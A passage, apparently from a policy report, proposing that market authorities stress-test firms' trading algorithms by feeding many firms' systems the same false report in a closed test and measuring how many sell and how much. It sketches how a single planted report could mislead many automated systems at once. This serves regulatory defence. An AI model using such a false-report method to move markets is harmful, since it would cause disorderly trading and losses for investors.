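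Testing by attack would do the most to fill the gaps in the scenario. European rules already require firms to check that their trading algorithms won't contribute to disorderly markets, and the AFM wants these tests to examine whether different firms' models act in step. An authority could also give the same false report to many firms' systems in a closed test. Counting the systems that sell would give *b*, the size of their orders would give *d*, and the overlap between firms would show how often one attack misleads many firms' systems at once. Firms would have to let the authority test the systems they actually use, and the authority would have to keep the results secret, since an attacker could use any reports that made most of the market sell.
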